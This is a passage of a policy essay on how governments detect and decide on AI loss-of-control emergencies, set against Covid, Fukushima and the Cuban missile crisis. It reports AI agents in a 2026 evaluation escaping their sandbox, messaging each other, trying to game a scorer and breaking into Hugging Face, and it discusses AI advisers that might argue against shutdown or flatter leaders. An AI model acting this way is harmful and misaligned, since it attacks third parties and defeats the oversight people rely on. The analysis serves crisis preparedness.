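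Calling a meeting requires much less evidence of a threat than ordering a shutdown. Suppose that convening ministers costs the equivalent of £1 million and, if the threat is real, has a one in ten chance of leading them to stop the agent in time. The meeting is then worth holding if the chance that the threat is real is above about one in 2,000. This supports the British manual's advice to activate COBR in doubtful cases and stand it down later, although a government that met for every risk this small would have too little time for other work.

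In a real emergency nobody would know the doubling time, and advisers would disagree about the probability. An order to disconnect might also fail. The rule still helps in questioning a proposal to wait, because whoever proposes it has to say what they expect to learn, by when, and how much damage could happen in the meantime.

### Britain's "lost month"

Britain's response to Covid-19 between January and March 2020 is the main documented case of a government putting off action on an emergency that was growing in this way. In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired senior judge Baroness Hallett, published its *Module 2 Report* on the decisions of the country's four governments. In her statement on the report, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month."

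All four governments had been warned. They knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus and a very large number of people would die. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. The general type of threat was not new either, since Britain had rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016.

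COBR met about the virus without Boris Johnson until 2 March, when he first chaired it. The middle of February was especially quiet because of the school half-term holiday and the parliamentary recess. According to passages of the report quoted by WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, the Cabinet did not meet between 14 and 25 February and COBR did not meet between 19 and 26 February. Johnson was staying at Chevening, a country house, and the Inquiry found little or no sign that anyone briefed him about Covid-19 there.

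According to a summary in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the report says Johnson was slow to act because he was optimistic that the virus "would amount to nothing" and was concentrating on other government priorities. Misleading reassurances from the cabinet and the health department made this worse. His optimism was different from hoping for better information, because someone who expects a problem to disappear has no particular report to wait for and no date on which to reconsider.

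Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, but *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) concludes that their administrations relied too much on the UK government to lead the response. They were relying on it in February, when Johnson, the prime minister, was not attending the meetings.

The report's best-known figure is its estimate that deaths in England's first wave would have been 48 per cent lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if the national lockdown had begun on 16 March instead of 23 March (Tanner, *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, 2025). RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, quotes Hallett as saying that the estimate runs to 1 July 2020.

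This figure comes from a model of an epidemic that never happened, in which lockdown began on 16 March. Modellers must assume how people would have responded at that point, when fewer had died and some might have been less willing to comply. They must also separate the effect of the legal order from that of precautions people were already taking. Locking down a week earlier would cut deaths by roughly 48 per cent if they were doubling every seven or eight days. If they had been doubling every three days, as in the invented example, the cut would have been about 80 per cent. The estimate therefore seems to be based on an epidemic that had already slowed considerably before the lockdown began. It runs only to July, so it leaves out any effect on later waves.

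Critics think the Inquiry gave lockdowns too much credit. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) accuses the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality, and says the Inquiry's choice of witnesses made its conclusion predictable. If voluntary caution was already bringing infections down by 23 March, the date of the legal order mattered less and the estimate of 23,000 is too high.

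That argument does little to answer the criticism of what ministers did in February. They could have met, expanded testing and prepared milder restrictions without locking anybody down, and the burden of these steps was small enough to justify them even if the worst case was unlikely. The burden of a national lockdown in early February might well have been too great to justify on the same basis. Hallett says the Inquiry does not advocate lockdowns, and believes that earlier restrictions could have made the March lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the delay increased the burden of acting as well as the number of deaths. The simple rule misses this effect because it treats the burden of acting as fixed.

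British ministers had daily case counts from other countries and could see the virus reach Italy before it spread widely at home. Leaders dealing with a rogue AI agent might have no comparable warning, so the British example probably understates how hard it would be to recognise an AI emergency in time.

### Hesitating over an AI attacker

Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI attacker makes professionals slower to act. Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia. They played through a simulation in which a foreign government was interfering in an election in their own country. Whyte assigned each participant to one of three versions. In the first, the control, the hackers were human. In the second, human hackers had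 help from AI. In the third, participants learned that a "strategic" AI program had orchestrated the whole threat.

According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants in the first two groups generally followed their training. Those who faced the wholly AI-driven threat were more hesitant, doubted their training and were more likely to ask for more intelligence. This supports the claim that professionals hesitate more when facing such a threat, but the school's account doesn't report how large the differences were.

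Participants knew from the scenario that an AI program was behind the threat, so their hesitation can't have come only from uncertainty about who had attacked, which preoccupied the groups in Robot Insurgency. Experience and education affected how people handled the AI-assisted attack but not the wholly AI-driven one. If the same is true of ministers and their advisers, a government can't rely on its most experienced officials to hesitate less.

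A small group did the opposite. Believing that AI could eventually replace their whole profession, they took reckless risks that contradicted their training. A leader who has decided that AI changes everything might therefore need to be slowed down more than hurried.

Hesitation was not necessarily a mistake in this experiment, either. Election interference does not usually double every three days, and it can be sensible to ask for more intelligence about an unfamiliar opponent. The same delay would be much more dangerous against AI agents that were copying themselves between data centres.

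### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested whether people would recognise a loss of control while it was happening. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they used Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software, to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

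The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August allows a fairly detailed reconstruction of who noticed what:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
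| 5 July | An alert followed Artifactory's collapse under the agents' activity | OpenAI took it offline, blocked some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity at OpenAI | The company began stopping ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched the Hugging Face case | It told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July |

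The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to realise that its own models were responsible. It had seen related behaviour some eight weeks earlier. Hugging Face was quicker and had already stopped the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting, KQED reported. The company had recognised that the attacker was an AI agent, but could not tell whose it was.

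The decision of 27 June is the most instructive. Staff had a good idea of what the agents were doing, and stopping a test would presumably have lost the company little more than some computing time, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. The on-call staff may have thought that agents misbehaving on an internal network could not do much harm, in which case they misjudged the size of the loss rather than its probability. However, stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, because the attack came from tests launched on or after 7 July. Somebody would also have had to ask why the agents were able to communicate, and hold up further testing until they had an answer. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot."

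The US government learned of this late. According to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026), OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its announcement. Since the company made the connection only on 20 July, officials probably had a day's notice at most. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

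Monitoring may have been a good choice by then, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI was shutting down the models involved, and a government order would have added little. The delay before officials heard anything is more worrying. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. If the damage had been doubling every three days, it would have grown eightfold in that time.

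No American law required OpenAI to tell them sooner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not defined a reportable AI incident and that state laws did not cover this one, whereas the European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A trigger agreed in advance can prevent delay only if it fits the event that happens, and California's did not fit this one. The state requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but an official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and the hack began during one.

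Legislators reacted within days. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to a news report on Lieu's website. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, complaining that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. On 4 August the White House told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish the framework it had been preparing for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

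The same administration had moved much faster in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 on a Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern. At 5:21 they told the company they were imposing export controls. The Commerce Department had found no significant concerns in its own tests of one of the models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes the restrictions to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to the other model. The White House later lifted the restrictions.

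The American government can act against an AI company in about four hours. In June it suspected a familiar adversary and had a legal power ready to use, and Anthropic bore most of the immediate burden. In July it had no foreign suspect, and the harm had stopped. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Speed can also lead a government to act without good reason, and outsiders still can't tell whether the suspicion justified the June order.

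Much about the July response is not public either. No official account shows exactly when the administration first heard, who took the call, or whether the NSC discussed it. The FBI declined to comment, Combs noted in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Three days after the announcement, neither company had given the attack's exact date, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding reporters' questions, according to Fortune (2026).

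OpenAI's technical report later gave the dates, but most of the information about who knew what inside the company still comes from OpenAI itself. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's handling of the incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable," as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

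## How information reaches the leaders and where it is lost

In July 2026 the American government depended on OpenAI to find out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if a developer reports promptly, its engineers will probably not brief the president themselves. Company executives and lawyers, a government technical office, intelligence analysts and the NSC staff may each rewrite an engineer's account before it reaches the president.

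### From the engineer to the president

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a record of a data transfer, about the size of the company's newest model, to an outside computer. The engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a copy of the model has left the company and a 40 per cent chance that the logging software is faulty. If a copy has left, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is already running somewhere. So the chance that a copy is running outside the company is 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

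Most strange log entries turn out to be caused by faults, so an engineer who sees one might spend the night looking for a fault before waking a manager. Only the company can see the logs, so nobody outside it can raise the alarm in the meantime.

The executives would probably ask their lawyers what to tell the government. A false alarm would frighten customers and investors, and if the company admits to a real escape, the admission might be used against it in a lawsuit. The lawyers can reduce both risks by writing that the company is investigating "an anomaly." This is true, but it leaves out the 60 per cent, so an official who reads it has no reason to hurry.

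A government technical office, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has staff who could assess the records if the company handed them over. With only a summary, they would have to send questions and wait for answers. They would also have to explain the problem to people who don't know what a model's weights are (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with a copy and enough computers run the model). When those people pass the message on, "the weights may have leaked" can easily become "the model may have escaped," which makes a possible theft sound like a loss of control.

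Intelligence analysts would compare the company's account with secret reports on foreign hackers. They might not be allowed to show their conclusions to the engineer, who could perhaps have quickly seen that their theory did not fit the records. They would also use words such as "likely," which different readers take to mean different odds. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

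The NSC staff then have to summarise the matter in a few lines and decide whether it can wait until morning. Depending on whose wording they keep, the president might read that a company is looking into an anomaly or that an AI model has escaped and is running on foreign servers, though the engineer's estimate of 30 per cent supports neither version.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't easily check the conclusion and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. No large organisation could work otherwise, since a president can't read server logs. But the doubts disappear along with the evidence, and whoever wrote the summary gains influence over the decision.

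March and Simon expected people to summarise more, and closer to the source, when information is complex and the organisation lacks good words for it. In an AI emergency, the most important summary may therefore be made inside the company, hours before any official hears anything.

Most briefings would have room for a line that keeps some of the doubt, such as "60 per cent likely that a copy has left, otherwise a logging fault, answer expected by 6 a.m." The president could also see from it what could be gained by waiting.

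A good briefing may still have no effect. According to *Missing Intelligence*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, American intelligence services knew a great deal about Iran during the 2026 war but appeared to have little influence on White House decisions.

### Fukushima

The nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, is the closest documented case of a private company holding information that a government needed. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down over the next few days. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had to decide whom to evacuate and whether to overrule TEPCO, but most of his information about the reactors came from the company itself.

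Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened, and both published their final reports in July 2012. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, led a commission for the Japanese parliament, and Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer, led a committee that the government had appointed.

TEPCO's own managers were badly informed. Most instruments had lost power, and Hatamura's committee found that managers at the plant and at headquarters in Tokyo believed for hours that an emergency cooling system at reactor 1 was working, when it had largely stopped. Headquarters therefore could not have told Kan the truth about reactor 1 that evening, however honest the company was.

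Under the official plan, TEPCO was to report to the nuclear regulator, and officials were to direct the response from a command post near the plant. The earthquake cut most of the command post's communications. The head of the regulator, an economics graduate, could not answer Kan's technical questions. Kan and his ministers worked on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, while the government's crisis staff sat in a basement where mobile phones did not work. A TEPCO executive joined the group upstairs but knew little beyond what his headquarters told him by telephone.

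In the early hours of 12 March, ministers approved a release of steam from reactor 1 to lower the pressure. Hours later TEPCO had still not released the steam, and its representatives could not explain why. Workers were struggling to open the valves without power, in the dark and in high radiation. Kan flew to the plant that morning to find out for himself.

During the trip Haruki Madarame, who chaired the government's nuclear safety commission, told Kan that there would be no hydrogen explosion. Madarame was thinking of the vessel around the reactor, which contained nitrogen instead of air. But hydrogen was leaking into the surrounding building, which exploded that afternoon. This was an example of uncertainty absorption, because Kan heard Madarame's conclusion without the mistaken assumption behind it. Kan's office learned of the explosion from television, more than an hour after it happened.

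Usable information also failed to travel back to the plant. That evening Kan's group discussed whether to cool the reactor with seawater, unaware that the plant had already started. TEPCO's representative telephoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop until the prime minister agreed. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then loudly ordered them to stop. He was probably right to keep cooling the reactor, but the government and TEPCO's headquarters now wrongly believed that the plant was not using seawater.

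All this time, TEPCO's headquarters had a live video link to the plant. Hatamura's committee found that officials at the regulator, though frustrated by slow reports, had not thought of connecting to the link or sending somebody to watch it. Kan ended this separation on 15 March by setting up a joint office at the headquarters. He went there because TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, had telephoned ministers about withdrawing staff, and they thought the company meant to abandon the plant. Kurokawa's commission found no plan for a complete withdrawal and blamed Shimizu's vague language for the misunderstanding.

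In 2016 a panel commissioned by TEPCO found that Shimizu had also told staff not to use the word "meltdown." The company did not publicly confirm the meltdowns until May 2011, two months after they happened.

The radiation forecasts are the most disputed part of the story. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radioactive material would spread. The damaged plant could not supply figures on how much was escaping, so staff ran the system with an assumed amount. The results could indicate the plume's direction but not how dangerous it would be. The regulator sent early forecasts to the crisis staff in the prime minister's office with a note that their reliability was low, and the staff did not pass them to Kan. The government first published a SPEEDI map on 23 March. By then some residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, into an area where heavy fallout later fell.

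In this case the information came with doubts about its reliability, and because of those doubts nobody passed it on. Telling a busy official only that a forecast is unreliable does not help much. It would have been more useful to explain that the forecasts might help with choosing a direction but could not show the dose.

The inquiries disagreed about how useful the forecasts would have been. Hatamura's committee thought they could have helped people choose when and which way to leave, while Kurokawa's thought them too unreliable to guide the first evacuations. Hatamura's argument is partly convincing, because a family choosing between two roads needs to know only where the wind is blowing. But the wind changed, and nobody knew in advance when the largest releases would come.

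An AI emergency could be easier than Fukushima in one respect, because a developer's monitoring might still be working, but it looks harder in most others. Leaders might lack several advantages that Japan's government had. Everyone in Tokyo knew within hours that there was an accident, the reactors stayed where they were, the law required TEPCO to report the accident, and Kan knew which company's headquarters to visit.

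### What Kennedy's advisers did not know

Sometimes no one in the government has the fact that leaders need. As DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the CIA underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba in October 1962. It estimated roughly 10,000, but there were more than 40,000. The Soviet force also had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. American photographs showed launchers that could fire either nuclear or conventional rockets, but ExComm had no confirmation that nuclear warheads for them were on the island. Americans learned only decades later that the warheads were there.

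Several of Kennedy's advisers favoured an invasion, and the troops might have landed within range of those weapons. Kennedy was wrong about the enemy's strength, and the blockade was safer because it did not depend on knowing it.

### Three suspects and one clue

Leaders who must respond to an attack usually have some evidence about who did it, but they have to judge whether it is enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps them do this. The numbers below are invented.

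An attack has shut down payments across the country. Before seeing any evidence, advisers give a 50 per cent chance that a hostile state did it, 30 per cent that criminals did, and 20 per cent that an AI agent was acting on its own. Then investigators find that the attack came through servers that the state's hackers have used. They estimate that they would find this clue in 60 per cent of attacks by the state, 30 per cent of attacks by criminals, who sometimes rent the same servers, and 20 per cent of attacks by a rogue agent.

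Under the rule, each suspect's new probability is their starting probability times the chance of the clue, divided by the total of the three products (0.43).

| Suspect | Before the clue | Chance of the clue if guilty | Product | After the clue | After counting the clue three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 70% | 92% |
| Criminals | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 21% | 7% |
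| Rogue AI agent | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | 9% | 1% |

The state is now by far the most likely culprit. Suppose the president is considering a missile strike on its cyber headquarters, and that striking an innocent state would do nine times as much harm as striking a guilty one would do good. The strike then makes sense only if the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, the average result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, a net harm twice as large as the good done by striking a guilty state.

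The same 70 per cent might easily justify sanctions that the president could lift the following week. If the harm of imposing them wrongly were a quarter of the benefit of imposing them rightly, they would be justified at any probability above 20 per cent.

The last column of the table shows how passing a report through several agencies could lead to a war. Suppose the cyber agency, the CIA and an allied government each tell the president that the state was probably responsible. If all three rely on evidence from the same servers but none mentions them, the president may mistake one piece of evidence for three. Counting it three times raises the estimated probability that the state was responsible to 92 per cent, which makes the strike seem justified. Uncertainty absorption makes this mistake easy because the reports contain only the conclusion, so nobody can see that the evidence is the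 same.

A capable attacker might also have planted the clue. If a rogue agent would use the state's servers to mislead investigators, the chance of finding the clue after an attack by one might be 60 per cent instead of 20. The probability that the state was behind the attack then falls to 59 per cent, and the probability that a rogue agent was rises to 24 per cent.

The rule also covers only the suspects that someone has listed. The list could leave out the possibility that the state launched an AI agent and then lost control of it, and so was responsible for the attack but unable to call it off. RAND's groups worried mainly about who was responsible, but leaders may also need to know whether anyone intended the harm. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) cites an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants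 were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. Proof that a malfunction caused the attack might therefore calm leaders less than expected.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

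*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board.

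Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war." CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had not immediately responded either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

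The formatting may have mattered as much as the original error. An analyst who pastes in a chatbot's answer shows readers where it came from. Once the answer was formatted like an ordinary report, readers had reason to assume that someone had done the usual checks. Human analysts also leave out uncertainty when they pass on their conclusions, but a commander can call them and ask how they know.

Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence, but aircraft were already in the air, and apparently no rule required the check. CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Its sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

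Going back to the evidence helps only if people act on what they find. Libnanews (2026) summarises another CNN report, in which three sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. One of the strikes they approved hit a school and killed nearly 200 people. If the sources are right, the doubts were on record and available to the commanders.

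### AI systems as advisers

An AI system can also be much closer to the leader than that analyst was, and suggest what to do. In December 2023 George Mason University ran a crisis game to compare AI advice with human advice. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game's two versions of the NSC's Deputies Committee, a group of officials just below cabinet rank. People played one committee, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played every member of the other. Both faced the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and a human team playing China responded to each separately.

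The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4, which mostly acted to limit the confrontation. The humans threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan holds, in preparation for an invasion.

This single game does not show that aggression works, because Americans were playing China and the China team was not fully separated from the humans' discussions. More usefully, GPT-4 proposed things the human players had not considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of these if an aide or an AI had suggested them. GPT-4 also ignored some direct questions.

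Newer models have acted aggressively in some wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. In an earlier set of wargames, reviewed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models were prone to sudden escalation.

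Payne's models were playing to win, which may have discouraged them from backing down, and they were acting as leaders rather than advisers. The effect of deadlines is more worrying for an acute emergency. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. A government that had tested an AI adviser in exercises without deadlines might therefore get quite different advice in a crisis.

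A model's advice may also change when the question stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking every question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across the models.

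An AI may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Human advisers change their minds too, but a president can't convene the same committee five times and compare the results. Repeating a question to an AI is easy, and if the answers differ, that is a reason not to rely on them. But an aide who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the AI gives it, and show the president only that one.

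The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of a related danger in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* She writes that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." A president who suspects China might ask for evidence that China was responsible, receive a well-written list, and take it as confirmation. DiNapoli, an army lawyer who thinks presidents will inevitably use such a system, also worries that a model that tends to agree with its user could create an echo chamber.

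Chivvis and Kavanagh share some of this worry but see more promise in AI advisers. They asked a group of experts to imagine responding to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with the help of an AI assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an assistant could question leaders' assumptions, argue against a favoured plan and widen the range of options, but could also deepen groupthink if people trusted it too much. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system reached its recommendations, which would have slowed the meeting down.

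The two positions are less opposed than they look, because much depends on what leaders ask. Asking what they have missed invites disagreement, and the players at George Mason would have welcomed answers to that question. But a model that tends to agree can easily do so when leaders ask whether a decision is right.

People may not notice how far an AI has influenced them, so careful wording does not remove the problem. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in data analysis to study a policy with an AI agent's help and recommend whether to keep the policy. At each analytical decision, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen at random without the specialists' knowledge. The specialists followed the agent on 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect on their final recommendation was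 weaker and may have been due to chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

If NSC staff behave the same way, they could sincerely present an AI's judgement to the president as their own. Three agencies that had consulted the same model might then appear to agree independently, and the president could count one judgement three times.

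### When the adviser may share the fault

In most crises, an AI adviser has no connection to the cause, but in a loss of control it might be a copy of the suspected system or a closely related model. Few companies make models good enough to advise a government, so the government may have bought its adviser from the developer of the suspected system.

A shared fault need not involve hostile intent. If training left the suspected model unable to recognise one kind of dangerous behaviour, an adviser built on the same model would probably overlook it too. If training gave the suspected model a tendency to avoid shutdown, the adviser might also argue against shutting it down, and its reasons might sound sensible.

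Reassurance from an adviser that shares a suspect model's fault should do little to lower officials' estimate of the danger. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. An unrelated adviser would call a harmless model harmless 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one harmless 30 per cent of the time. If it calls this model harmless, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 7. If the adviser shares the fault and would call a dangerous model harmless 90 per cent of the time instead of 30, the same verdict lowers the probability only to 19 per cent.

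DiNapoli suggests building a president's AI from several agents with separate data, so that if one makes up a fact, the others may never see it. That would help against an isolated mistake, but not much against a fault in the underlying model if all the agents ran on the same one. Using another developer's model is a better safeguard, though models trained on similar data by similar methods may share some weaknesses. Officials would also want to keep the adviser off any network that the suspected system could reach, since in July OpenAI's agents found a way to leave each other messages.

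Refusing all help from AI would also have drawbacks, as some of the Robot Insurgency players pointed out. No human team could read millions of log entries in a night. Officials could still use an AI adviser they did not fully trust for work that people can check, such as finding suspicious entries for an engineer to examine. They could also test the adviser by adding known examples of dangerous behaviour to the records and seeing whether it reported them. If it missed them, officials would know not to assume that the other entries it had not flagged were safe.

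## How agencies compete for control of a crisis

If officials in Washington received a report that an AI model had escaped, several agencies would have reasons both to take charge and to want another agency to do so. The president would then have to deal with their disagreements as well as the emergency.

### Allison's three models

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out three ways to explain what a government does. They lead to different predictions about an AI emergency, such as one in which a developer reports that a copy of its newest model might be running on servers in several countries.

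Allison's rational-actor model treats the government as a single person who lists the options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one that best serves the country's goals. An outsider could then predict the response from those goals and the evidence alone. If disconnecting the servers would probably prevent more damage than it caused, the government would try to disconnect them.

The organisational-process model treats a government's actions as the output of large agencies following their routines. Cybersecurity officials would tell federal offices to update their software, FBI agents would collect evidence for a trial, and the armed forces would offer whatever plan they had on file. In 1962 the US Air Force had a plan for bombing Cuba as part of an invasion but none for destroying only the missiles. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) recounts that the Air Force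 therefore talked of some 500 sorties, though there were only about 40 known missile sites. The Air Force had also classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not promise to hit them all. Kennedy had already chosen a blockade by the time civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile.

In the governmental-politics model, policy comes out of bargaining among officials whose jobs give them different interests, an idea best known by the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit." The result may be a compromise that nobody wanted. For example, if the Pentagon wanted to attack the foreign servers running the AI and the State Department wanted to ask other governments for help, they might agree to attack half the servers and ask for help with the rest, which would anger those governments and leave the AI running.

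### What survives the critics

Krasner thought Allison had badly underrated the power of the president, who appoints the heads of the agencies, can dismiss them and decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy's job as attorney general gave him no claim to a say about missiles, but he was one of the most important members of ExComm because the president trusted him. The secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, first called for diplomacy while the generals urged force. When a missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, ExComm decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base, and President Kennedy overruled it. Krasner also found Allison's theory suspiciously convenient for politicians, who might rather look helpless than take the blame.

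Krasner conceded that agencies can set policy by themselves when the president is not paying attention, and that a president who is short of time may have to accept the options they have ready. Both conditions are likely in the first hours of an AI emergency. Krasner also found Allison more convincing about how agencies carry out decisions. During the blockade, the US Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew that it had made contact with the Soviets.

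Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object to Allison's logic. They argue that simple rules can produce complex behavior, as in chess, which has only six kinds of piece, each with simple rules, but a practically infinite number of possible games. In their view, Allison was therefore wrong to assume that agencies with simple routines would behave in simple, predictable ways. They also ask why a president would need to bargain with people he can dismiss. If ExComm's decision was a compromise that no one intended, Kennedy must have wanted something other than the blockade, and Allison gives no evidence that he did. Allison's version of the rational-actor model also ignores uncertainty and hardly considers how an opponent might react, so its failures are weak evidence against rational-actor models in general.

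Officials who argue in a crisis meeting may share the same goals and disagree only about the facts. If two officials both want to stop a runaway model but disagree about whether it exists, a compromise won't help, and they need someone to check the servers.

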